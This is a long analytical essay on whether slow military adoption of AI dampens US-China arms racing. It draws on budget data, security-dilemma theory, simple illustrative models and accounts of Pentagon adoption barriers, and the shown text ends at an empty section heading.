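# Does slow military adoption of AI reduce the arms race between the United States and China?

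## What counts as an arms race, and as military adoption?

An arms race is a competition in which two rivals each build up military power faster than usual because the other does. Since at least 2015, researchers, officials and newspapers have applied the phrase to artificial intelligence, often with the United States and China in mind. One response to fears of such a race, the calming argument, is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, each side expects this of the other, and so neither has much reason to rush. Critics reply that no military can safely assume its rival will be slow, and that rivals have surprised governments before.

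People on both sides of this dispute use "arms race" and "adoption" loosely. Defining the terms resolves some of the disagreement, or at least shifts it to other questions.

### Wallace's test

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) is the best-known case against the phrase "AI arms race". Its author, Paul Scharre, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. He took his definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, under which two or more states are in an arms race only if their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, their capabilities are roughly comparable, and their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of the rivalry itself, not domestic causes.

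Wallace used growth in military budgets to quantify "abnormally". Budgets historically grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25. A state can modernise its forces with a particular rival in mind without being in an arms race. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union later raced to build nuclear weapons. Other scholars set different thresholds, and some give no number, but their definitions commonly include growth well above normal.

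Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the arms race conditions of interdependence and comparable strength, but that military spending on AI was too small to qualify. Bloomberg Government had counted about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 percent of a total above $700 billion.

Scharre had not changed his mind by December 2025, when 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, published an interview with him. He now put the figure at "about 1%", which he took to mean that AI was "not even a priority", whatever senior officials said, whereas the F-35 fighter was. He was again citing a Bloomberg count, already a couple of years old, so this is probably not a fresh measurement. He instead saw an "adoption competition". If the leading American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, but the US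 military is five years behind the frontier, or more like ten, then a one-year lead in the laboratory doesn't help on the battlefield, and the advantage goes to whichever military learns to use the technology.

The spending argument is incomplete, though, because Wallace's test concerns how fast military spending grows, while Scharre's figure is a share of one year's budget. A tiny share can grow quickly. It can also buy a lot, because private companies pay for most AI development and the Pentagon comes in late as a customer. Scharre replies that adding the private money would make the total larger but the word "arms" even less fitting, since most of that money has nothing to do with weapons. That seems right about the word, but it doesn't show that the military effect is small.

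### What the newest budgets change

For a while, spending figures continued to support Scharre's view. The Pentagon's fiscal year 2026 request gave autonomy its own section for the first time, at $13.4 billion out of nearly $1 trillion, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. That is a little over 1 percent, and $9.4 billion of the autonomy money was for unmanned aircraft (Breaking Defense, 2025). Even the $13.4 billion figure is uncertain. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) shows how widely the money was scattered, and Scharre says the department has no good internal answer for what it spends on AI.

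The fiscal 2027 request, released in April 2026, includes $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", about 7 percent of the $1,450 billion total, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Some $46 billion of that would go to government-owned AI infrastructure, meaning computing centres at home and abroad and containerised computers for use in the field. Another $53.6 billion would go to drones and defences against them. Funding for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, would rise about 240-fold in a single year, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

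Not all of this money is for AI. The drone money includes $14.4 billion for shooting down or jamming drones and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack. Counting only the lines with AI in their names gives $48.9 billion, or 3.4 percent of the request. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) also describes the drone package as a multi-year investment, and MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, says the same of the AI infrastructure, so dividing either sum by one year's budget overstates its annual share. Still, both three and seven percent are well above one percent.

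The change is even larger by Wallace's own measure. The whole request is about 42 percent above the previous year's budget, and that growth rate is about four times his threshold for an arms race.

But the $102.5 billion has only been requested, and all of it is in a one-time package of $350 billion that Congress would have to pass separately through reconciliation, the procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. In November 2026 Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a package of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators had by then moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into their regular defence bill. Their summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion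 for drones and counter-drone systems, with $3 billion for the office that had hoped for $54.6 billion. Funding for the AI infrastructure is at greater risk. Its procurement line had no money in earlier years and has no regular funding in this request either, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

Without the $350 billion, the remaining $1,100 billion is only about 8 percent more than the year before, and adjusting for inflation would bring the increase closer to Wallace's ordinary range. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the committee's bill the largest regular defence budget in American history in real terms, but adds that it comes to 3.22 percent of GDP, well under the Cold War average. The Pentagon might protect autonomy at the expense of other things, in which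 case AI's share of the budget could rise while the total hardly changed. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, talked of giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones.

So "about 1 percent" no longer describes what the Pentagon asks for and is out of date as a measure of American intentions. But the new request is not enough to establish an arms race by Wallace's standard, which requires growth that comes from the rivalry and is abnormal on both sides at once. Much of the pressure on this budget comes from the war with Iran and the munitions it used up, and no American budget can establish abnormal growth on both sides.

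### Models, fielded systems and money

When people say that America and China are racing, they may mean competition over spending, over building the best frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at a given time), or over getting working AI into military units.

Companies run the contest in frontier models. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes it as largely a business competition, in which revenue and market share are the most reliable signs of who is ahead. He objects to the term "AI arms race" because, he argues, AI is a software tool that is hard to make lethal, and many steps lie between having good software and having more power. He points out that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, though the internet changed a great deal.

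Armed forces also compete in fielded systems, where a country's position depends on how many units use AI routinely and how well they use it. A country could lead in developing models but trail in military use. Scharre thinks the United States and China have access to roughly the same technology and finds it unclear which is better at using it.

The argument that slow military adoption calms the arms race applies more to some of these contests than to others. Slow adoption directly slows the contest in fielded systems, but it need not slow the contest in models at all if customers and investors drive it. Spending can also rise quickly while fielding remains slow, because it is easier to approve money than to use it. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier one-time funding package almost a year after Congress passed it.

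### From a model to a unit that uses it

Military adoption is the whole process of getting from an available technology to trained units using it routinely and at scale. The adoption lag is how long that process takes. For example, software that sorts drone video can save an analyst from watching ten hours of empty road to find one truck, and the lag is the time between that software becoming available and trained units using it routinely and at scale.

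Military adoption of AI to analyse drone footage, for example, begins with a model that can recognise vehicles in video. Commercial developers may already have one, trained on ordinary footage. Someone then has to turn it into a product by adapting it to military video, connecting it to the drone's data link, getting it running on a classified network and building an interface that a tired analyst can understand.

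Then a command has to buy it. The Pentagon has a budget account meant for software, but only as a limited pilot. According to Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, commands buy most such tools from the same account that pays for training and maintenance, and the Iran war has drained that account. Lackey's company sells planning software to the Pentagon and has an interest in the remedy he proposes, a dedicated budget line for AI. Still, it is plausible that a headquarters could want the software, have orders to adopt it and spend the money on flying hours instead.

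The military should then test the system, because a model that finds trucks in desert footage may miss them under snow or camouflage, and an enemy will try to fool it. In his 2021 article, Scharre uses the V-22 Osprey to show the danger of rushing tests. Under schedule pressure, the aircraft's managers ran 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. He fears that militaries will also rush AI testing in a "race to the bottom," with each side fielding systems early because it believes the other is about to field its own.

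Analysts then have to learn when to trust the software and when to check it, and commanders have to learn what to ask of it. The 2027 request includes $4.3 billion for this kind of work with autonomous systems, including exercises and training for operators and planners.

The last step is doctrine, the military's agreed way of fighting. If the software finds targets in seconds but approval for a strike still passes through four headquarters, the military gains little until it changes the chain of approval. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that in most military revolutions, such as the introduction of tanks, working out how best to use a technology matters more than getting it first. The Senate committee also criticises the lagging pace at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology and the "slow and incomplete" way in which lessons from modern battlefields reach training and doctrine.

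These steps overlap and move at different speeds. A better model can replace an old one in an afternoon if the product, the contract and the trained analysts are already in place. A military can therefore be slow to adopt the first system of its kind but quick to adopt later ones.

### The security dilemma

Scharre thought military AI could be dangerous even though it failed the arms race test. He preferred to call the problem a "security dilemma", in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its classic statement in a 1978 article. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival less safe can sometimes help a state, since it may deter an attack. But if the rival responds, both may end up poorer, or in more danger, than if neither had acted. In one of Scharre's examples, one side lets machines make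 decisions because they are faster, and the other may feel it has to follow, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge.

In Jervis's account, how bad the dilemma gets depends on whether it is easier to attack than to defend, and on whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If defence is easier and states can tell the arms apart, a nervous state can build fortifications without alarming its neighbour. If attack is easier and they can't tell them apart, a state that only wants to be safe has to buy the same arms as an aggressor, and each side has a reason to strike first. The mixed cases fall in between. If defence is easier, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, even when it can't tell what the rival intends. If attack is easier but the arms can be told apart, a peaceful state can at least show its intentions by what it chooses not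 to buy.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Drones over Ukraine make it hard for either army to gather troops for an assault without being seen, which helps the defender. Ukraine has also used cheap drone boats to sink or damage Russian warships worth far more. Scharre thinks attackers currently have the advantage in cyberwarfare, because one overlooked flaw is enough to get in. AI that searches code for flaws could offset that advantage if defenders use it and install the repairs.

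AI software does badly on the second variable because the same program can serve both defense and attack. A program that finds software flaws for an owner to repair can also find them for an intruder to exploit. Video software that watches a coast for an invasion fleet can also pick out targets for that fleet's missiles. Observers can photograph and count tanks and ships, but as Scharre told Rodriguez, there is no comparable way to know whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting. An update can change what a drone can do without changing anything visible to a satellite. The later steps of adoption are probably easier to observe, since large exercises and new units are hard to hide. From these, observers can tell that a military is learning to use AI, but they learn much less about what it intends to use AI for.

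## Why might slow adoption calm the race?

The calming argument relies on the later steps of adoption being slow as well as visible. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Military advantage comes from adopting a technology, not from inventing it.
2. The American and Chinese armed forces both adopt slowly.
3. Each side knows this of the other.
4. States race less when a threat will mature late and visibly.

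If all four are true, neither Washington nor Beijing needs to treat a breakthrough in the other country's laboratories as an emergency. The breakthrough will take years to change what any army can do, which gives the other side time to watch and respond.

This version of the argument is pieced together from several writers, none of whom makes it in full. The one who supplies most of it still expects military powers to feel pressure to race.

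In *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Collins, who worked at the AI company DeepMind and then on AI policy at the White House, discussed whether the United States is in an arms race with China. He said the answer depends partly on how the term is defined. Against the label, he pointed out that private laboratories and universities do most of the work on AI, that Western laboratories worry more about each other than about Chinese ones, and that the two countries are each other's leading research partners. He still accepted that there was some racing. His reasons for doubt all concern competition to develop AI models, not slow military adoption. The notice for a talk by Wim Howson Creutzberg in the series *AI Policy Tuesdays* comes closer to the argument. According to the notice, people who say "if we don't do it, China will" often give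 little thought to how quickly the military and the economy adopt AI.

### Advantage comes from adoption

The main source for this premise is Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden. In his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argues that a military can adopt a new way of fighting only if it has the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

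Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). His favourite example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but the British were the best in the world at using battleships and saw carriers mostly as a way to launch planes to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking power, and they changed naval warfare. Similarly, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and concentrate its forces quickly.

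The theory also helps predict which uses of AI a military will adopt quickly. The financial factors are the cost of the hardware and whether companies are already developing the technology for their own customers. The organisational factors are whether the new system disturbs what the military thinks its main job is, or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Software that sorts drone video does neither, so Horowitz expected the Pentagon to find it fairly easy to adopt. By contrast, the Navy passed over an armed aircraft based on the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot. It spent the money on a drone that refuels crewed jets.

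Invention was not enough in these cases, but it can be. The United States did not have to rethink its whole way of fighting before it could destroy Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. How much slow adoption matters therefore depends largely on whether advanced AI will be more like the carrier or the bomb.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI's military effect will be at least as sudden as the atomic bomb's. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines a billion superintelligent scientists, and robot factories that produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Militaries without such help would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. He allows that unknown frictions could slow this down, but in his scenario much of the usual delay disappears because machines do the engineering and manufacturing.

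Horowitz argues in an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that this kind of thinking rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will arrive at a single moment and bring a sudden jump in what a country can do. The second is that a technical breakthrough is the same thing as government adoption, which he says is contradicted by the history of military innovation. He compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and thinks anyone looking for the AI equivalent of the nuclear weapon is "missing the point".

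People who disagree about whether to race towards superintelligence largely agree about what the answer depends on. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing, argues that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if its military capability leapt ahead very fast and the technology undermined existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity. A reply in the discussion of the essay *National Security Is Not International Security* accepts the case for racing if superintelligence follows quickly from AGI, adding offensive power costs very little, and armed forces adopt the technology exceptionally fast.

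Even without bureaucratic delays, AI might give only a modest military advantage, because enemies adapt. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that war is so competitive that the other side's responses would limit the easy victories open to even a perfect intelligence. This supports the calming argument only if the weaker side survives long enough to respond.

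### Slow on both sides

The usual argument that slow adoption calms the race compares America's lead in AI models with the time armed forces take to adopt them. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, Chinese models that anyone can download are about three to six months behind the best American ones, or closer to seven by the research group Epoch AI's estimate. Armed forces need years to absorb AI, so on this account the American lead means almost nothing militarily. Scharre's "adoption competition" rests on the same comparison.

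In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general theory of why absorption takes so long. They distinguish invention (a new method, such as the large language model), innovation (a product built on it), adoption (a decision to use the product) and diffusion (the wider spread of its use). Each stage has its own limits on its speed, so a laboratory can move fast without the later stages keeping up. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

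Some of their evidence concerns safety. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is little help to a doctor still deciding whether a patient has it. Errors like that are hard to find in advance when a model is complicated, so careful institutions stick with older and simpler methods.

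They also point to factories, whose owners had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity. The gains came only when owners redesigned the factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults said they used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey is old, but having a tool is still different from relying on it, which is much the same as Horowitz's point about the carrier.

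In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about this. This helps the argument that slow adoption calms the race, because impressive laboratory results do not refute it.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their argument, saying that it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that their essay does not cover. The exclusion matters most where they discuss arms races. They see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other into careless use of AI, because the resulting accidents would mostly hurt the country that allowed them. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race, although nuclear weapons did. In that comparison,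 military AI plainly corresponds to nuclear weapons.

So the calming argument can use their reasons but not their conclusion, and not all of the reasons apply equally well to armies. An army that has to change its chain of command is much like a factory owner who has to move all the machines. The army may be worse off, since a factory runs every day and an army rarely fights. But lawsuits, regulators and lost customers restrain armies less, and Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, argues that militaries therefore adopt faster than civilian institutions.

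The speed of adoption also varies within a military. Slow adoption is most believable for uses of AI that require a military to reorganise, and much less so for those that fit into what it already does. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, described to ChinaTalk how Ukrainian units use AI to guide attack drones over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the pilot's signal. An average pilot hits the target perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, and a highly trained one up to 75 percent. With AI guidance, the rate is above 80 percent after about half an hour of training. Adoption-capacity theory would predict quick adoption here, since the units already fly the drones and don't need to reorganise. Scharre told Rodriguez that he expects the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, where there are no physical logistics to wait for.

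Two slow militaries also need not be equally slow. Horowitz worries that American companies will lead in breakthroughs while old bureaucracies, the budget system and the relationship between the president and Congress hold the US government back. China might get the technology later but "adopt the upside faster". In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Collins reported that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found nearly the opposite. Ding thinks China is relatively better at innovation and worse at diffusion, and that the reverse is true of the United States. Both could be right, because Ding's claim is about whole countries and Horowitz's is about governments.

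### Why a slow rival might be reassuring

Slow adoption reassures both governments only if each believes that the other is slow and that the other isn't frightened. Suppose American officials believe that the PLA is adopting AI slowly, but suspect that Chinese officials think the Pentagon is moving fast. Then they should expect China to speed up out of fear, and they have to prepare for that.

Officials in Washington and Beijing could in principle learn from experience to expect each other to adopt AI slowly. Horowitz notes that by 2018 the Chinese navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to get good at them, and that the Soviet Union had tried for decades and failed. Foreign navies could watch both efforts. But he doubts that AI will be so easy to follow, since new software does not change how a drone looks, so he expects countries to "assume the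 worst". This is a prediction, and it would take evidence to establish whether officials in the two capitals do expect each other to be slow.

The last premise is that a government does better to wait for a cheaper and more reliable system if it can see a threat coming with time to spare. If it buys military AI early, it gets an immature version, ties up money that it could use elsewhere, and may alarm its rival. But whether it has time to spare also depends on how quickly it can respond. Suppose China needs ten years to adopt some system and the Pentagon notices after two, which leaves eight years of warning. If the Pentagon could respond in six years, it could put off the decision for another two. If it needs ten, it is already two years late. A slow military may therefore have good reason to start early, even when its rival is also slow.

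Horowitz comes nearest to defending this premise in a ChinaTalk interview, when asked whether China might attack the United States to stop it reaching AGI first. He thinks this is unlikely because it would make sense only if AGI were a finish line, if coming second were worthless, and if progress were so visible that the attacker knew what to hit and when. A government with even slight doubts about these conditions would probably prefer to wait and try to catch up.

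That is sensible but incomplete. Starting a war with a nuclear power is about the most dangerous thing a government can do, while funding another AI programme is fairly ordinary, so doubts strong enough to prevent a war may do nothing to prevent the funding. Visibility is also less reassuring than the calming argument assumes. A state that expects to catch up is reassured by it, but a state that expects to lose for good can use it to decide when to strike.

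At the end of his 2018 paper, Horowitz himself predicts security dilemmas whether military AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, states will fear that a rival could get ahead with something they can't readily copy. If it spreads quickly, they will feel they must rush just to keep up. This seems to contradict the idea that slowness calms a race, but part of the disagreement comes from two different meanings of "slow", which a little arithmetic helps to separate.

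### How large could a lead become?

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose AI eventually adds a fixed amount to each side's military capability, which each side gains evenly over N years. One side starts D years after the other. After t years, the early starter has t/N of the full amount and the late starter has (t − D)/N, so the largest gap is D/N of the full amount, provided D is no longer than N.

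| Early starter needs | Late starter needs | Head start | Largest gap | Gap closes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 years | 2 years | 50% | 6 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 2 years | 20% | 12 years |
| 4 years | 10 years | 2 years | 80% | 12 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 5 years | 50% | 15 years |

The first two rows best support the calming argument. The head start is two years in both, but when both militaries take ten years instead of four, the largest gap falls from 50 to 20 percent. The Cipher Brief's comparison works the same way. If a lead of three to seven months in models became an equal head start in adoption, and both militaries needed five years to adopt, the largest gap would be 5 to 12 percent.

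Slow adoption lowers the stakes of the race if both militaries are similarly slow, but raises them if one is much slower than the other. If one side needs four years to adopt AI, and the other starts two years later and needs ten, the second will be 20 percent of the way there when the first finishes, a gap of 80 percentage points. Even if they started on the same day, the gap would reach 60 points. Slow adoption therefore gives no reason for calm to a Pentagon official who thinks the US military is slow but isn't sure about China's.

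The model also helps explain Horowitz's warning. He uses "slow diffusion" to mean that a technology spreads slowly from one country to another, so the first to use it keeps its advantage for a long time. In the model, that is a large D. The calming argument depends instead on a large N, meaning that each military takes a long time to absorb a technology once it starts. Horowitz thinks that AI developed for ordinary customers will spread quickly between countries because anyone can buy or imitate it, but that software for directing a whole battle at machine speed has no close civilian equivalent and may be hard to copy. The calming argument therefore suits commercial AI much better than battle-management software.

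In practice, the head start and the adoption time are probably related. The head start includes the detection delay, which is the time it takes to learn that the rival has begun, and the time it then takes to decide on a response. A military that is slow to adopt AI may well be slow at both. In the last row of the table, both sides need ten years to adopt, but the late starter begins five years after its rival, and the gap returns to 50 percent.

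Slower adoption makes the gap smaller, but it also makes the gap last longer. If both sides need four years to adopt, the 50 percent gap lasts for two years and closes by the sixth year. If both need ten, the 20 percent gap lasts for eight years and doesn't close until the twelfth. Slower adoption is safer if the main danger is that a large lead tempts someone to attack, though this is less clear if the danger is years of pressure from a rival with a modest but dependable advantage.

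Slow adoption may calm the race less if capability rises unevenly. Electric factories and aircraft carriers both suggest that a technology can exist for years with little effect until people work out how to organise around it. Suppose the first eight of the ten years are preparation and the whole benefit arrives in the last two. A two-year head start then produces a gap of 100 percent, because the early starter finishes just as the late starter begins to benefit. The other side would at least have eight years in which to notice the preparation.

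### What delay does to a spiral

Neither side in that model speeds up because of the other, and an arms race by definition requires that they do. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, wrote down the standard equations for this between the world wars. With a delay added, and with his extra term for standing grievances left out, they are:

dx/dt = k·y(t − τ) − a·x

dy/dt = k·x(t − τ) − a·y

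Here x and y are the two sides' arms. The coefficient k measures how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and the coefficient a measures how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. Because of the delay τ, each side reacts to the arms its rival had τ years ago.

If the two sides start out equal, their arms eventually grow at a steady rate r that satisfies r = k·e^(−rτ) − a. With k = 0.6 and a = 0.5, again as an illustration, r is 0.1 without a delay, and arms double in about 7 years. With a five-year delay (τ = 5), r falls to about 0.026 and doubling takes about 26 years. In that time governments change, treaties become possible, and the technology that caused the worry may become obsolete.

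But the arms still double. With k = 0.4 they decline, halving in about 7 years without a delay and about 22 with one, so delay slows disarmament as well. Growth gives way to decline where k equals a. At that point r is zero, so e^(−rτ) is 1 for any τ and the delay drops out of the equation, which means that delay can slow a spiral but does not determine whether there is one.

Slow adoption therefore calms the race only if it weakens each side's reaction as well as delaying it. In this model, that depends more on officials believing that their rival is slow than on the rival actually being slow. If that belief makes them respond less to each new programme, k falls, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 is enough to turn a build-up into a decline.

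Governments also try not to react to old information, by having intelligence agencies estimate what a rival has now and will have later. If both sides estimated each other's present strength correctly, the delay would disappear and arms would again double in 7 years. If both overestimated it by 50%, a k of 0.4 would have the same effect as a k of 0.6, and two states that would otherwise disarm would enter an arms race.

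## How slowly is the US military adopting AI?

The calming argument's second premise is that both armed forces adopt AI slowly. This is easiest to check for the United States, because auditors, reporters and former officers publish a lot about its military. The evidence is mixed. In early 2026 the US military used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help choose targets in a war with Iran. But at about the same time, the Pentagon office responsible for making military AI trustworthy had filled only three of its ten posts, and the Pentagon's best-known drone programme had recently delivered hundreds of drones after promising thousands.

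### Eight barriers

The most thorough case that the US military is adopting AI slowly is Jake Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, which the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published in August 2026. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who now works at the research institute GovAI, drew on his own service and interviews with Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers, people at defence companies and academics. He sorted the obstacles into eight kinds: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing requirements, the difficulty of fitting new equipment into units, and human oversight. His case study is the autonomous drone, which can navigate, make decisions and carry out a mission without a person controlling it.

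Steckler cites about ten interviews, which are a good way to find barriers to adoption but a poor way to measure them. He doesn't estimate how many months of delay each barrier causes. He also says drones are among the hardest kinds of military AI to adopt, so his paper on drones probably makes the Pentagon look slower than a study of software would.

The other barriers matter only if the drones work, and small drones can't carry much computing power. The best object-recognition models that fit on them perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions. Enemies will also try to fool these models, as US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. More training data would help, but it is scarce. The driverless-car company Waymo has over 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, but nobody has similar data for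 future battlefields. The US Navy keeps only a tiny share of the data its warships produce.

Steckler saw cultural inertia first-hand in the Army. In Iraq in 2006, an Army brigade paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and its commander reported that mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95. When the Army tried the idea again in 2014, it chose the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone that took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat. The Army still kept the programme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persevering with it. A count of units with Shadows that year would have overstated how successfully the Army had adopted them.

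The bureaucratic barrier is mostly the purchasing system. The Pentagon has abolished its slow process for deciding what it needs, though Steckler points out that companies at least learned from it what to build. The department also lost about 8 percent of its civilian staff in 2025, along with much experience.

Congress adds a political barrier. For more than a decade the Air Force has wanted to retire the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, and spend the money on a drone that better resists jamming, but the appropriations committees have repeatedly stopped it. Jack Shanahan, the general who first ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, felt he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes" after he asked House appropriators for money to experiment with and they wanted a line-by-line account of it.

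Manufacturers also have to build enough drones. Ukraine uses about 9,000 a day. The United States restricts Chinese parts in weapons, and one manufacturer says this makes building a drone there "literally 100 times more expensive". Money alone won't fix this quickly, because some parts have no American supplier.

Testing can take longer than all the work before it. In 2012 the Navy hired Northrop Grumman to develop the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in response to an urgent request. The helicopter first flew a year later, but the Navy spent six more years developing and testing it before clearing it for operations, and decided to get rid of it in 2024. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks, which is reasonable for drones cheap enough to throw away. In 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent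 and its budget by 80 percent. Steckler thinks cuts like these could slow adoption, because soldiers avoid equipment they don't trust.

Some of the hardest work in adopting AI begins after the software is delivered. In 2024, while the Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of one warship put off installing an AI-based software update because he wasn't sure about using it in combat. The crew had no doctrine or training for it. Even a well-trained unit is slowed by the need for human approval. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. An autonomous drone gains little from its speed if it has to wait for the same permission.

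These barriers come roughly one after another, so removing one saves only the time it took. The Fire Scout's quick contract did little to speed up its adoption. A defence secretary can waive the department's own rules with a memo, but can't create a battery industry that way. Steckler expects that a war for national survival would remove most of the barriers, but not all.

### Replicator

Replicator is the clearest example of how these barriers combine. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 and promised several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, tried to save time by using money the armed services already had instead of asking Congress for a new budget line.

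By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. The Switchblade had also done badly in Ukraine, because its early testing hadn't prepared it for heavy jamming.

In interviews with Steckler, two officials who worked on Replicator blamed the bureaucracy. Because the money came through the services, the services insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the aircraft. One office then managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another as a munition. The programme came with no new doctrine, so units received drones without guidance on how to fight with them.

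Hundreds of drones in two years is still fairly quick for the Pentagon, and a more recent project was faster. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS, and the military was flying it in combat against Iran less than a year later. The company copied the design from Iran's Shahed drone, so it did not have to prove a new idea. It is unclear how many the company can build. LUCAS is better evidence about cheap drones than about AI, but it shows that the Pentagon can move fast when a small firm offers something simple that already works.

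### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress. Its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examines Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. In February 2026, the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI. That month, the office that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

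The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO's auditors that they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials in four parts of the department said that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council clear roles and a schedule and to deal with the staffing shortage.

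It's unclear whether an empty oversight office is evidence of slow adoption. If the office mainly holds projects back, the vacancies should speed them up. But the Pentagon's 2022 plan was based on the idea that people would adopt AI sooner if they were given good reason to trust it, and the Navy captain's decision to put off the update fits that idea. Both effects are probably real, so with fewer checks, tools may reach users sooner, but users may take longer to rely on them.

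GAO recommended that the Pentagon work out who belongs to its AI workforce, but the department doesn't expect to finish until March 2027. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) also found that Pentagon policy did not require anyone to collect lessons from AI purchases. With these gaps, the Pentagon will find it hard to put experienced people where it needs them and may well repeat its mistakes.

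### The push for speed

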